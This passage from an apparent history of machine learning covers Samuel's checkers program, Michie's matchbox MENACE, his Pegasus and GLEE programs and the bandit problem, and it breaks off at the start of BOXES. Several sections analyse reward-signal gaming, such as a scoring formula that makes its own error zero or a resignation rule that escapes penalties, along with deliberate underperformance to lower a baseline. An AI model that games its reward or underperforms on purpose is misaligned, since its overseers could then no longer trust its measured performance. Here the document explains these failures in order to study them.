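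To learn, the program also scored each position directly, without looking ahead, and saved the result. After its move and the opponent's reply, it compared this saved score with the backed-up score of the new position. Samuel called the difference *delta*. If delta was positive, the direct score had probably been too low, so the features that had raised it needed more weight and those that had lowered it needed less. A negative delta meant the reverse. The program kept a running record of how often each feature's sign agreed with the sign of delta, and set the weights from that record instead of changing them straight away.

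The program could therefore learn at almost every move without waiting for the end of the game. In Samuel's first test series, games averaged 68 moves, 34 to a side, and about 20 of these caused changes to the scoring formula.

He recognised a "logical difficulty" in this arrangement, because the only available measure of performance was the same scoring formula that the program was meant to improve. He answered that looking ahead makes the quality of the formula matter less. A crude formula may give the wrong score to a position in which a capture is about to happen, but three moves later the score will reflect the missing piece. The program then learns by making the direct score closer to the score found by looking ahead.

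### How to make the error vanish

Under that description, the score need not have anything to do with checkers. If the formula gives every position the same value, the direct score always equals the backed-up score and delta is always zero. The program is then perfect by its own measure, but it has no basis for preferring one move to another.

Samuel pointed out in a footnote that the program might keep only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. He therefore included the program's lead in pieces in every score, with a weight that learning could not alter, and wrote that this prevented the useless solution.

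The table applies four scoring formulas, with invented weights, to one imaginary exchange. At first the two sides have the same number of pieces and the program has a mobility lead of 3. Looking ahead, it finds that it will be one piece up with a mobility lead of 2.

| Scoring formula | Direct score | Backed-up score | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × piece lead + mobility lead | 3 | 12 | +9 |
| 32, the number of playing squares | 32 | 32 | 0 |
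| 10 × piece lead + 32 | 32 | 42 | +10 |
| 10 × piece lead − 10 × lead in occupied squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safeguard works in the third row because winning a piece changes the score no matter how many constants the program adds. It fails in the last row because each piece occupies one square, so the adjustable second term exactly cancels the fixed first term and every position scores zero again. A large fixed weight makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Samuel's program could reverse the sign of its adjustable terms, and he deliberately included redundant terms, so at least partial cancellation was possible, though he did not report seeing it.

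The fixed term also set the program's goal. Samuel noted that if the experimenter reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which it played to lose its pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them. He described the sign as in effect one of the instructions that defined the task. A lead in pieces usually goes with winning, but the object of the game is to leave the opponent unable to move.

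The difference between a good score and a win also mattered in the program's other learning method, which stored positions with their backed-up scores. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win for the stronger side. Samuel realised that once the program had stored all these positions as wins, every move would look equally good, and it could play on indefinitely without finishing the game. He therefore reduced each score slightly for every move of look-ahead, so that a near win scored higher than a distant one. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed for lack of this "sense of direction". The reduction resembles setting g below 1 in U's feedback loop, though Samuel introduced it for a different purpose.

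### What happened in the games

Besides delta, the program used game results to change its weights. During self-play, one copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights for the whole game. A neutral part of the program decided which copy had won or was ahead at the end. If it was Alpha, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If it was Beta, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program usually set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. Game results could therefore penalise, though slowly, an evaluation that had made delta small but lost games.

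In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them came back to the top with their signs reversed. By the end, human opponents described the program as a better-than-average player, though Alpha had lost five of its last seven games. Those losses don't show that it was getting worse, because Beta had been inheriting Alpha's improvements. Samuel judged the learning surprisingly fast but erratic, and traced much of the trouble to the training signal:

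- **Opponents' mistakes.** If the opponent blundered, the program's prospects improved and delta was positive, whether or not the original position had been any good. The program credited its own features for the other side's error. Samuel made it respond more cautiously to positive deltas.
- **Spectacular moves.** The program ignored small deltas, so the credit went to positions just before a dramatic capture and not to the quiet moves that had prepared it. Samuel let the comparison stretch further back until delta was large enough to count, and admitted that this could sometimes put the credit too early.
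- **Old scores.** In early versions, the saved score came from weights that the program had since changed. The weights then swung back and forth, which he compared to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. Recalculating the saved score with the new weights was the cure.

Samuel also kept the program from settling too early on a correlation for a new term. After one move, the term would have either agreed or disagreed with delta on its only trial, giving a correlation of 1 or −1. He therefore had the program treat each new term as if it had already appeared 16 times with no correlation, so the first move shifted the correlation by only a sixteenth.

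With these and other changes, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of the first 28 games in a second series. The program was much more stable, but the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Beta adopted new weights less often, partly because a programming error disabled the procedure for some of the tests. Samuel had also tightened the rule so that Beta copied Alpha's weights only if Alpha had a majority of wins. He was concerned partly that Alpha might gain an early advantage and still win after its scoring formula had degenerated.

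Samuel explained the need for resets by comparing the program to a climber stuck on a minor peak, where every small step leads down. A later reading, not found in the 1959 paper, is that some resets may have freed the program from self-consistent formulas that had little to do with winning. Either explanation fits a run of losses to Beta. Samuel already had a measure that could have helped to separate them, which was how well a formula's ranking of moves matched the choices of checkers masters in published games. A formula on a minor peak should still match those choices fairly well, while a merely self-consistent one should not. He reported this measure for formulas he had tried out for the storage method, from 0.2 for the worst to about 0.6 for the best, but not for formulas just before a reset.

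Samuel's later work relied more on the masters. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported an improved method of learning from published games, and tables that scored combinations of features. Samuel thought the new program was much better than the old one. In an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he conceded that it had not fulfilled the hopes for it, because even players below master level had found weaknesses and learned to steer it into positions that it played very badly. He wrote that the program's improvement was largely "a triumph of brute speed" and that it had credited or debited all its parameters "more or less" indiscriminately.

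## MENACE: reward counted in beads

Donald Michie built MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, from about 300 matchboxes. It gave the same reward in beads to every choice it had made during a game. Samuel's complaint that his checkers program credited or debited its parameters almost indiscriminately would also apply to MENACE. The machine had no scoring formula, did not look ahead, and received only the final result of each game. Newell doubted that a machine could learn anything from the final result alone in the time available. The result is useful in noughts and crosses because the game is small, with at most four real choices for the opening player.

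Michie had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. According to Rodney Brooks's *Machine Learning Explained*, the two played chess every week in a pub and discussed how to program a computer to play it. By 1960 Michie was teaching surgical science at the University of Edinburgh. Computer time was scarce and he had little access to it, so he built MENACE from matchboxes. He published the design in a 1961 essay, *Trial and Error*, and described it again in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963).

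### Choosing a move by shaking a box

MENACE always played first, as Noughts. Every position it could face on its turn had a box with a drawing of the position on the front, and positions that differed only by a rotation or a reflection shared a box. The beads inside came in up to nine colours, one for each square of the board. If symmetry made two squares equivalent, only one of them had beads, so the opening box held three colours: white for a corner, lilac for the middle of a side and gold for the centre.

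A game went as follows:

1. The operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forwards.
2. The beads roll towards a V-shaped partition, and the first to arrive settles in its point.
3. The operator plays the square that matches this bead's colour, and leaves the box open.
4. The human opponent replies, and the operator finds the box for the new position.
5. When the game ends, the operator pays every open box. After a win, each gets three extra beads of the colour it played, and after a draw one extra bead. After a loss, the operator takes away the bead that the box played.

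The parameters are the numbers of beads of each colour in each box. Brooks, who simulated the machine on a computer, counted 1,087 parameters and 1,720 beads at the start. The ninth move needs no box because only one square is left.

In the first tournament, Michie played against MENACE, operated it and judged the results. Nothing in the boxes represented three in a row, so only the person at the table could tell who had won. An operator who misread the board could have added three beads after MENACE lost, and nothing in the machine would have shown the mistake.

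### What one game does to a box

At the start, the opening box holds four beads of each colour, 12 in all. Any one opening therefore has a probability of 4/12, or 33%. After one game with that opening, the probability becomes

- 7/15, or 47%, if the machine wins;
- 5/13, or 38%, if it draws;
- 3/11, or 27%, if it loses.

A box for the machine's fourth move starts with only one bead of each colour. Three squares are empty at that point, so suppose the box holds three beads. A win raises the chance of playing the chosen move again from 1/3 to 4/6, and a draw raises it to 2/4. A loss removes the move's only bead, and no later win or draw can restore it, so the machine can never play that move from that position again.

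Michie intended this difference. He argued that later choices were probably more responsible for the outcome, so he put fewer beads in the boxes for later moves, where the same reward would then change the probabilities more. The table compares boxes with three colours at each stage.

| Machine's move | Beads of each colour at the start | Probability after a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
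| First | 4 | 47% | 38% | 27% |
| Second | 3 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Third | 2 | 56% | 43% | 20% |
| Fourth | 1 | 67% | 50% | 0% |

One loss is enough to justify permanently removing a fourth move. The opponent can only have won on the next move, so the machine either failed to block a threat or was already in a lost position. The operator also takes a bead from the opening box, although a loss is weaker evidence against an opening. A sound opening may still lose because of a blunder two moves later.

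SNARC's capacitors favoured recent activity on every reward, but MENACE's starting bead counts did so only while the boxes were close to their original contents. A fourth-move box used in ten wins holds 33 beads, so one more game changes its proportions less than it would have changed those of a new opening box.

This also distinguishes MENACE from Bush and Mosteller's path-independent models, in which the current probability is enough to predict the effect of the next reward. In MENACE, a colour with one bead out of three has the same probability as a colour with 100 out of 300, but one win raises the first to 67% and the second to only 34%.

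Losses have a further peculiarity. If a colour makes up a fraction p of a box with N beads, taking one away gives

p′ = p − (1 − p)/(N − 1).

The drop is smallest when p is close to 1. In a box of ten beads, the probability of a move with nine beads falls from 90% to 89% after a loss, while the Bush–Mosteller rule with θ = 0.9 would lower it to 81%. If only one colour is left, a loss brings the box closer to being empty but doesn't change the machine's behaviour.

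### Why draws were worth a bead

A natural scale for the three results is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If v is the value on this scale, MENACE's payments are

payment = 2v + 1,

which gives 3, 1 and −1. The 2 only makes the steps larger. The constant 1 rewards the machine for whatever it happened to play, regardless of the result, and it shifts the *baseline*, the level against which an outcome counts as good or bad. For his first tournament Michie reckoned a draw a good result. A later program of his used a baseline that moved with recent results.

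When every move from a position leads to a draw, no move is better than another, but each visit still adds a bead of the colour just played, which makes that colour more likely next time. Mathematicians call this a *Pólya urn*, in which someone takes out a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. On average the proportions stay where they started, but in any single urn they drift and then settle at a level that depends mainly on which colours happen to come out early.

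The effect is stronger when a box starts with fewer beads. Over an endless run of draws, a box that starts with one bead of each of three colours has a 75% chance of ending up with one colour making up more than half its beads. If it starts with four of each colour, the chance is about 34%. The clock-rewarded machine in the Bush–Mosteller example drifted until it almost always turned the same way. A box usually stops short of that, because each new bead changes the proportions less than the last.

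Such a preference does no harm in a position where all moves draw, but it does when one of the moves would have won. If a new late box holds one winning move and two that only draw, the first visit has a two-in-three chance of strengthening a drawing move, which lowers the winning move's chance of being picked from 33% to 25%. The winning move will probably catch up, since it gains three beads each time the machine plays it, but the reward for draws has delayed it.

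### The first tournament

Michie played 220 games against the machine. The science writer Martin Gardner reported in his *Scientific American* column, *How to build a game-learning machine* (1962), that the tournament lasted two days. Matthew Scroggs, in *MENACE* (2015), puts the playing time at 16 hours, or between four and five minutes a game.

The machine lost easily at first. Gardner wrote that after "17 moves" it had abandoned every opening except the corner. He must have meant 17 games, because emptying the opening box of its side and centre beads takes at least eight losses, and 17 moves would cover only about five games.

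Noughts and crosses is a draw from any first move if both sides play correctly, so side and centre openings are sound. The machine probably dropped them because the moves drawn from its later boxes were still almost random and lost the games. This is premature fixation caused by poor credit assignment, and it was harmless only because the remaining opening was also sound. Once the first box held beads of only one colour, no result could have brought the other openings back.

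After the 20th game the machine was drawing consistently. Michie then tried to beat it with unsound variations, replies that a careful player would avoid. These worked for a while because each unfamiliar reply led to boxes that still had their starting stock of beads. MENACE could not apply what it had learned in one box to another, even if the two positions called for the same idea. Eventually it learned to handle these variations too, and Michie gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

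Michie plotted the tournament as a line that fell one step when MENACE lost, rose one when it drew and rose three when it won, and he used the slope to measure the machine's skill. The steps match the number of beads removed from or added to each box used in a game. Since every game uses the opening box, the line also shows how many beads that box had gained or lost. Eight wins in ten games would have raised the line by at least 22 steps. A player who makes no mistakes cannot lose at noughts and crosses, so the steepest part of the curve reflects Michie's mistakes as well as the machine's skill.

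Brooks never saw his simulated machine play as well after 220 games as Michie reported, and he said other people's simulations hadn't either. He suspected that Michie had trained the machine with carefully chosen games and then played rather randomly against it. Gardner's account supports at least part of this, since Michie did choose his variations deliberately. The tournament shows that the machine learned to handle the lines Michie tried, which is a narrower achievement than becoming the "master player" Gardner described.

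### A blunder that earns beads

The payments depend on how a game ends, so they depend on the opponent. In this position the machine is O and has to make its fourth move:

```
O . .
O . X
X O X
```

X threatens to complete the right-hand column, so the only sound move is to block at the top right. Playing the centre or the top middle leaves the threat open, and a competent opponent then wins at once. An opponent who chooses at random between the two remaining squares takes the winning one only half the time.

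| Machine's move | Result against a random opponent | Average payment | Payment against a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right (block) | Win half, draw half | +2 | +1 |
| Top middle | Win half, lose half | +1 | −1 |
| Centre | Draw half, lose half | 0 | −1 |

Playing the top middle ignores a threat that could lose the game on the next move, yet against random play it earns one bead on average, as much as a certain draw. Playing the centre neither gains nor loses beads on average. If the box starts with one bead for each of three moves, the machine has a one-in-six chance of playing the top middle and winning the first time it uses the box. The blunder then has four of the six beads, and removing it would take four losses instead of one.

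With enough games, MENACE should come to favor the blocking move because it earns more reward on average. But Brooks counted 183 boxes for the fourth move alone, and a random opponent spreads the games across them. In 200 games, the average fourth-move box would be used about once at most. Michie thought learning was enormously harder against random play than against an expert, who keeps the game to a small part of the possible positions.

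Oliver Child, a school student in Brussels, saw the effect when he rebuilt the machine. He built it from real matchboxes, found it very slow to operate and wrote a computer version. As he reported in Chalkdust's *Menace*, he first trained it with hundreds of games against a program that moved at random. It improved, but it sometimes made irrational moves when Child played against it himself. He thought this was because the random program had often failed to block, so the machine's wins had reinforced whatever moves came before them.

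Brooks measured the same weakness. He trained MENACE from scratch for 4,000 games against one of three opponents, then stopped changing the beads and tested it against all three. The table gives the percentage of games it lost.

| Training | Lost to a random player | Lost to a perfect player | Lost to a player with 25% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 76% | 53% |
| Random player | 6% | 72% | 30% |
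| Perfect player | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Player with 25% random moves | 2% | 1% | 2% |

After 4,000 training games against a random player, MENACE did hardly better against a perfect player than it had with no training, and in some runs it did worse. Training against a perfect player taught it to draw every time, usually within about 200 games, but it never won a training game and so learned little about exploiting mistakes. It learned best from an opponent that played well but sometimes slipped.

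Whether the irrational moves count as signal gaming depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim was to win the most games against this particular opponent, a move that relies on the opponent's errors may be good play. Child wanted a good player in general, and a random opponent was a poor test of that, like the pressure plate at the wrong end of the maze. The top-middle move above is a simpler case. The block earns more even against the random player, so a machine that favors the top middle does so because of lucky results.

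A reader commenting on Scroggs's post pointed out that a careful human can also exploit the machine, winning almost three times as often as they lose without it learning to avoid the losing moves. Each loss by the machine takes one bead from a box, and each win adds three. A line of play that loses three games in every four therefore keeps its beads, as long as the human deliberately loses the fourth.

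Adding beads as a reward also makes successful moves very hard to unlearn. In Brooks's simulation, the total grew from 1,720 beads to between 2,300 and 3,200 after 200 games. After 4,000 games it could exceed 35,000, with as many as 6,500 for a single move in a single box, far more than a real matchbox could hold. When he stopped adding beads to any move that already had 100, learning usually slowed, so the large numbers helped somewhat.

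### Empty boxes

A perfect opponent causes the opposite problem. By Brooks's figures, an untrained MENACE draws 24% of its games against one and loses 76%, so the opening box loses an average of 0.52 beads a game. If MENACE did not improve, the box's 12 beads would last about 23 games. MENACE has to start drawing at least half of its games before then, or it will run out of opening moves.

Child ran into this problem when he trained his version against a perfect program. The machine lost so often that some of its boxes ran out of beads, including the opening box. People who have rebuilt MENACE say that it "resigns" when the box for the current position is empty. Child responded by putting more beads in the opening box, but the machine then took longer to learn. With eight beads of each colour instead of four, one loss lowers the chance of choosing that opening from 33% to 30%, rather than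 to 27%.

Scroggs also recommends larger stocks in the early boxes. He took his own set of 304 matchboxes to the Manchester Science Festival, where it played about 300 games against the public over a weekend. In *MENACE at Manchester Science Festival*, he reports starting the first day with eight beads for each of the three openings. The machine learned faster than its operators had expected, so they reset it for the second day with four beads for each of the nine squares, including those equivalent by symmetry. The opening box then held 36 beads, with 16 for corners, 16 for sides and only four for the centre.

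Brooks never removed the last bead from a box, so his machine never had to resign. But a box with one bead left would always produce the same move, however often the machine lost. The machine could then learn to avoid that position only through changes to the beads in the boxes for earlier moves.

The machine might go unpunished if it resigns, depending on what the operator does next. Gardner gave a clear rule for a smaller machine that played hexapawn, a game with three chess pawns on each side of a three-by-three board. It needed only 24 boxes (Scroggs counts 19 positions), and each box started with one bead for every legal move. The machine got no reward for winning. After a loss, the operator removed only the bead for its last move. If the machine came to an empty box, it resigned, and the operator removed the bead for its previous move.

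Under this rule, the machine is always penalised for resigning, and it never discards a sound move. A last move that lets the opponent win at once is bad. Once all the moves in a box have proved bad, the position is lost, so the move that led there was bad too. The penalties work backwards from the end of the game, one move at a time. Gardner's machine played second, which is the winning side in hexapawn, and in a typical tournament it was playing perfectly after 36 games and 11 defeats. He noted that adding beads for wins might win more games in a short tournament, although bad moves would take longer to disappear.

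Michie's 1963 paper has no rule for an empty box. Child and Scroggs describe resignation without specifying what happens to the beads that the machine has already played in that game. There are two plausible readings:

- **Resignation counts as a loss.** The earlier boxes each lose a bead, so the machine gradually stops entering the position. The empty box escapes, but it has nothing left to lose.
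- **The game is void.** No box loses a bead, and the moves that led to the empty box go unpunished.

The void rule would allow signal gaming. Suppose a perfect opponent always answers a corner opening in the same way, and the box for the resulting position is empty. Every corner game then ends in resignation, and the corner beads stay at four. Meanwhile the side and centre openings lose about half a bead a game until the machine learns to draw with them. If they run out first, MENACE will open in the corner and resign in every later game, and never lose another bead. The machine cannot choose to resign, since no bead stands for resigning. It would keep doing so only because the operator had removed the beads for the other openings.

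If the opening box is empty, both rules have the same result. The machine has made no move, so there is no bead to remove or add. Readers of Scroggs's post found this state in his online version. One reported that after about 40 games it kept resigning on an empty board, and another let it resign a couple of hundred thousand times. The machine can gain a bead only by playing one, so more training cannot help and somebody has to refill the box.

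The operator was also the only one who added beads to the boxes or removed them. MENACE could influence these changes through the result of the game, but no bead stood for an instruction to add more beads.

### Disagreements in the record

Michie wrote in 1963 that the machine had 287 boxes, one for every essentially distinct position the opening player could encounter. Brooks counted 304 such positions: one for the first move, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth. Others who have rebuilt the machine also use 304. Brooks adds that Michie gave the number as 288 in a 1986 paper.

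Brooks counts 17 positions in which X has two ways to complete a row and O can block only one, and 17 is also the difference between 304 and 287. Michie may have left out boxes for these positions because they were already lost, but this is a guess from the matching numbers, and it does not fit his statement that the 287 covered every position.

A comment on the blog brainwagon casts doubt on some later accounts that name R. A. Chambers as a co-builder of the machine in 1961. The commenter, "Roger", evidently Chambers, recalled that Michie supervised his master's dissertation in 1965, on a computer version of the noughts-and-crosses learner, and then invited him to Edinburgh to work on BOXES.

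The most important disagreement between the sources about MENACE's rewards concerns draws. Michie and Chambers wrote in their 1968 paper on BOXES that a draw left the beads unchanged. Gardner's 1962 column and Michie's 1963 paper both give a bonus of one bead for a draw, and the tournament graph rises by one step for each draw. The earlier sources are better evidence for the first tournament. The 1968 statement might describe a later version, or Michie and Chambers might have simplified or misremembered.

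If draws had added no beads, they would have left the boxes unchanged, so there would have been no drift in drawn positions. But against an opponent who never loses, the machine could never have gained a bead. The opening box would have lost an average of 0.76 beads a game at first, instead of 0.52, and its 12 beads would have been gone after 12 losses.

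## Michie's game-learning programs: what counts as a good result

On a computer, Michie could change the value of a draw by changing a number. In 1963 he reported a simulation of the matchbox machine on a Pegasus 2, done with help from D. J. M. Martin of the computer maker Ferranti. The program played both sides at about one game a second, fast enough to play MENACE's 220-game tournament in under four minutes. Either side could learn or play at a fixed standard, from random to expert. Michie found that when both sides moved at random, the opening player won about twice as often as the other. Brooks later got about the same ratio, with the opening player winning 59% of games and the other player 28%.

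### Odds instead of beads

The program stored the probability p of each move as odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplied the odds after a game. Michie gave an example with two possible moves, whose probabilities are 2/5 and 3/5, so the odds on the first move are 2:3. The program plays the first move and wins. The multiplier for a win at that stage is 2, so the odds become 4:3. The probability of the first move therefore rises from 2/5 to 4/7, and that of the second falls from 3/5 to 3/7.

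For a loss, the program used the reciprocal of the winning multiplier. Here that is 1/2, which would change the odds from 2:3 to 1:3 and lower the probability from 2/5 to 1/4. A win followed by a loss at the same stage therefore returns the odds to their original value, while in a matchbox it would leave two extra beads. Odds can halve indefinitely without reaching zero, so the program had no equivalent of an empty box.

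Michie gave no separate multiplier for a draw in this first version. In his later formula, a draw has a multiplier of 1 when the average result is 0, so it changes nothing. If the first version worked the same way, this could be the source of the 1968 statement that draws left MENACE's beads unchanged, but that is a guess.

MENACE's starting bead counts depended on how far a move was from the beginning of the game. The Pegasus program counted from the end and gave weaker reinforcement to moves further back. An opening move might be eight moves from the end of a long game but only five from the end of a short one. Michie argued that the defeat in five moves is stronger evidence against the opening. If the multipliers at those distances were 1.2 and 1.5, an opening's probability would fall from 33% to 29% after the long defeat and to 25% after the short one.

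This makes the penalty for a slow loss smaller than the penalty for a quick one. If every move in a position loses, the program learns to favour the moves that lose slowly. That is sensible in noughts and crosses, because a longer game gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake. A designer who wanted lost games to end quickly would think the program was reducing its penalty without playing any better.

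### Too much reward, too soon

In the first trials, Nought learned against a Cross that moved at random. Neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie thought this was "almost certainly" because the reinforcement was too strong, so the program formed preferences too early and never fully unlearned them. Cross had similar trouble when it learned against a random Nought.

The arithmetic of odds makes this plausible. If two moves start at even odds and the multiplier is 4, three lucky wins with the first move raise its odds to 64:1, so the program will then try the other about once in 65 visits. With a multiplier of 1.1, the same three wins raise the first move's probability only to 57%. Adding a bead has less effect as a matchbox fills, but the multiplier's effect on the odds doesn't weaken with experience, so ten wins at a multiplier of 2 take even odds to 1,024:1.

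But Michie reported no run with weaker reinforcement, which would have been the obvious test. Random opponents may also have been part of the problem. Brooks's simulated MENACE still lost 6% of its games to a random player after long training against one. Brooks also tried a player that did not learn. It completed a row if it could, otherwise blocked the opponent's row, and moved at random when it could do neither. This player lost 4% of its games.

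When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. As each learner improved, it became a better trainer for the other, because blunders no longer led to wins. However, two learners can also settle into a few familiar lines of play and handle those well without being prepared for others, much as Brooks's machine did after training against a perfect player. Michie's paper includes no test of the two Pegasus learners against an unfamiliar opponent.

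### A baseline that moves

Michie then changed the program to evaluate each result relative to its past results. It seemed obvious to him that a draw should be rewarded if the program had usually been losing and punished if it had usually been winning. He called this moving baseline a "sliding origin".

Let V be the value of the latest result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Let μ (mu) be a weighted average of past results, in which each step back in time multiplies a game's weight by a decay factor D between 0 and 1. If M is the ordinary multiplier for a win at that stage, the program now multiplies the odds by

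M^(V − μ).

With M = 2 and an average of 0.5, a win multiplies the odds by 2^0.5, or 1.41. A draw multiplies them by 2^−0.5, or 0.71, and a loss by 2^−1.5, or 0.35. The table shows the formula applied to a move with a 40% probability before the game.

| Average of past results | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (mostly losing) | ×2.83, to 65% | ×1.41, to 49% | ×0.71, to 32% |
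| 0 | ×2, to 57% | ×1, stays at 40% | ×0.5, to 25% |
| 0.5 (mostly winning) | ×1.41, to 49% | ×0.71, to 32% | ×0.35, to 19% |

The program approximated the formula by applying the decay to the average of each set of 100 games, so the baseline lagged behind the learner's latest results.

A moving baseline can undo the effects of early luck. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between a move with an average result of 0.6 and one with an average of 0.4. With a fixed baseline of 0, playing either move strengthens it on average. If bad luck has reduced the better move's probability to 25%, the program plays the worse move three times as often. In powers of M, the better move's odds then change by an average of 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = −0.15 a game. Whenever the better move's probability is below 40%, its odds tend to keep falling.

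With a moving baseline, μ is about 0.45 at that point. The better move now earns 0.15 on average and the worse one −0.05. The better move's odds change by 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = +0.075 a game, so they recover. The average change is positive at any probability between 0 and 1, though it is very small near either end.

Noughts and crosses has many positions, though, and Michie's average covered whole games, not results from each position. Suppose the program usually wins, so μ is 0.5, but sometimes reaches a position where blocking always draws and anything else loses. The draw is the best result available, yet each block lowers the odds of blocking by half a power of M. A blunder lowers its own odds by one and a half powers, which raises the odds of blocking by the same amount. If the program blocks with probability p, the average change in the odds of blocking is

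−0.5p + 1.5(1 − p),

which is zero at p = 0.75. The program would go on blundering about one time in four, however long it trained. With a fixed baseline of 0, the draw would cost nothing, each loss would favour the block, and the blunder would gradually disappear. This follows from the formula and is not something Michie observed.

Michie reported no results for the moving baseline. In the 1963 paper, he promised a sequel on how learning changed with D and with the two constants that set the multipliers. The second paper in the series came out in 1982, and by then he was writing about rule-based learning and whether people could understand what a machine had learned.

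### Doing badly on purpose

If a learner's new results are judged against its own past results, it could in principle perform badly for a while so that ordinary results would look good afterwards. Economists have studied a similar problem in factories. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) analyses an enterprise whose current performance partly determines its future targets, so it has to weigh a larger reward now against a more ambitious target later. According to Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, managers and economists had long recognised that firms respond by producing less than they could.

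Michie's formula gives a learner less reason to lower its baseline deliberately than the factory has. After each game, an exact running average μ moves towards the result V by a fixed fraction, 1 − D, of V − μ. The sum of V − μ over a run of games therefore equals the change in the baseline μ divided by 1 − D. With D = 0.9 and a baseline of 0.5, ten deliberate losses lower the baseline to about −0.48 and lose the learner 9.8 points. It earns the same 9.8 points as the baseline climbs back to 0.5, so its net gain is zero. A firm can still come out ahead because a lower target saves it effort, but the program had no such effort to save.

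It also could not lower its baseline on purpose. Its parameters were the odds of moves in particular positions, which could not represent a plan lasting beyond one game. Reinforcement could not have taught it to do so by accident either. The average never falls below −1, so a loss never multiplies the odds by more than 1, and no losing game can strengthen the moves in it. A lower baseline can benefit only the moves that the program plays in later games.

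However, the learner's results affected the standard for judging them, whereas MENACE's rewards were fixed. After a run of losses lowered the average, the program could strengthen a move that only drew when another would have won. This effect would fade as the average recovered.

### GLEE and three early losses

Michie and Chambers's 1968 paper on BOXES described another program for noughts and crosses, GLEE, the Game Learning Expectimaxing Engine. *Expectimaxing* means averaging over the opponent's possible replies and choosing the move with the best expected result. GLEE took whichever move looked best, while MENACE and the Pegasus program drew their moves at random according to beads or odds.

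GLEE once had two possible replies. It lost the first three games in which it tried the better one, then played the worse one for 2,000 games. The last column of the table uses Michie's earlier scale of 1, 0 and −1.

| Reply | Won | Lost | Drawn | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one GLEE kept playing | 62% | 18% | 20% | 0.44 |
| The one it abandoned | 75% | 16% | 9% | 0.59 |

After three losses, the better reply's average was −1, the lowest possible. The other reply was winning most of its games, so GLEE kept playing it. GLEE could have corrected the misleading average only by playing the better reply again. With the better reply, it would have had about 260 more wins and 40 fewer losses over 2,000 games.

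At a loss rate of 16%, the chance of three losses in a row would be about 0.4%. But GLEE was probably still playing its later moves badly. By Brooks's figures, when both players move at random, the first player loses 28% of games and the second loses 59%, so the chance of three straight losses is 2% going first and 21% going second. The early results may have been due more to GLEE's poor play later in those games than to any fault in the reply.

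This is premature fixation rather than signal gaming. GLEE received correct results, and they measured what its designers wanted, success at the game. Its mistake reduced its reward, whereas the rat on the misplaced pressure plate still got its food. GLEE had too little evidence about the better reply. More games with that reply would have exposed the error, but the two replies are so close that telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 200 games of each.

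### The two-armed bandit

GLEE's choice is an example of the *two-armed bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces two arms with unknown chances of paying out and wants to win as much as possible. Each pull wins or loses money and gives information only about the arm pulled, so a player who pulls the arm that looks better learns nothing about the other. Michie worked on this problem around the time of GLEE, and his *List of Publications* includes a 1967 research memorandum called *The two-armed bandit*.

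Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described the problem in terms of two coins. The player gets a dollar for each head and nothing for tails, and has to decide which coin to toss each time without knowing how either is biased. Robbins thought this was a simplified form of the general question of how to learn from experience.

Suppose two coins come up heads 75% and 62% of the time, like GLEE's chances of winning with each reply. A player tosses each coin once, then always tosses the one with the higher proportion of heads so far. If the better coin first shows tails and the worse one heads, which happens 15.5% of the time, the better coin's proportion is 0. The worse coin's proportion can fall but never reach 0, so the player never tosses the better coin again.

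Robbins analysed a rule that avoids this trap. The player keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. In the long run, this loses at most about 17 cents a toss compared with always tossing the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking with it can lose 50 cents. But the rule never settles on the better coin either. With GLEE's winning rates, it would produce heads about 70% of the time, compared with 75% for the better coin.

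Robbins then gave a rule and showed that, with probability 1, it brings the player's average winnings toward those of the better coin. The player schedules some tosses of each coin in advance and otherwise tosses the coin with the higher average so far. The scheduled tosses of each coin must continue forever but become so rare that their share of the total approaches zero.

For GLEE, the schedule could require the better reply in games 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the worse one in the games immediately after. These trials would take up 88 of the 2,000 games. Even if the better reply lost its first three games, it would overtake the other at its 32nd trial, in game 1,024, given average luck afterwards. This could easily happen several hundred games earlier or later, because the replies differ little compared with the variation from game to game.

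Another solution is to start with estimates that are too high. If GLEE had credited each reply with 16 wins at the start, three losses would have left the better reply with an average of 0.68. The worse reply's average would have dropped below that as its real results came in, and GLEE would have gone back to the better one. Samuel's device of 16 imaginary trials with no correlation would not have had this effect, because a neutral starting estimate of 0 is lower than the 0.44 that the worse reply was earning. BOXES used a related remedy, a target that rose with the program's own performance.

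## BOXES: learning from failure alone

BOXES learned a task that could end only in failure, unlike a game of noughts and crosses, which can end in a win, a draw or a loss. A cart ran on a straight track of fixed length and carried a pole, hinged at the bottom, that could fall left or right. Every 0.05 seconds the program chose a direction, and a motor pushed the cart that way with a fixed force. The program could not leave the motor off. A run ended when the pole leaned too far or the cart reached the end of the track.

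If the pole leans to the right, pushing the cart to the right brings the base back under it but uses up track. The cart can travel left without dropping the pole only if the pole leans left, and tipping the pole left means pushing its base to the right. A cart near the right-hand end may therefore have to move a little closer to the end before it can move away. A controller that only avoided the nearest danger would never learn to do this.

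### Earlier pole-balancers had a teacher

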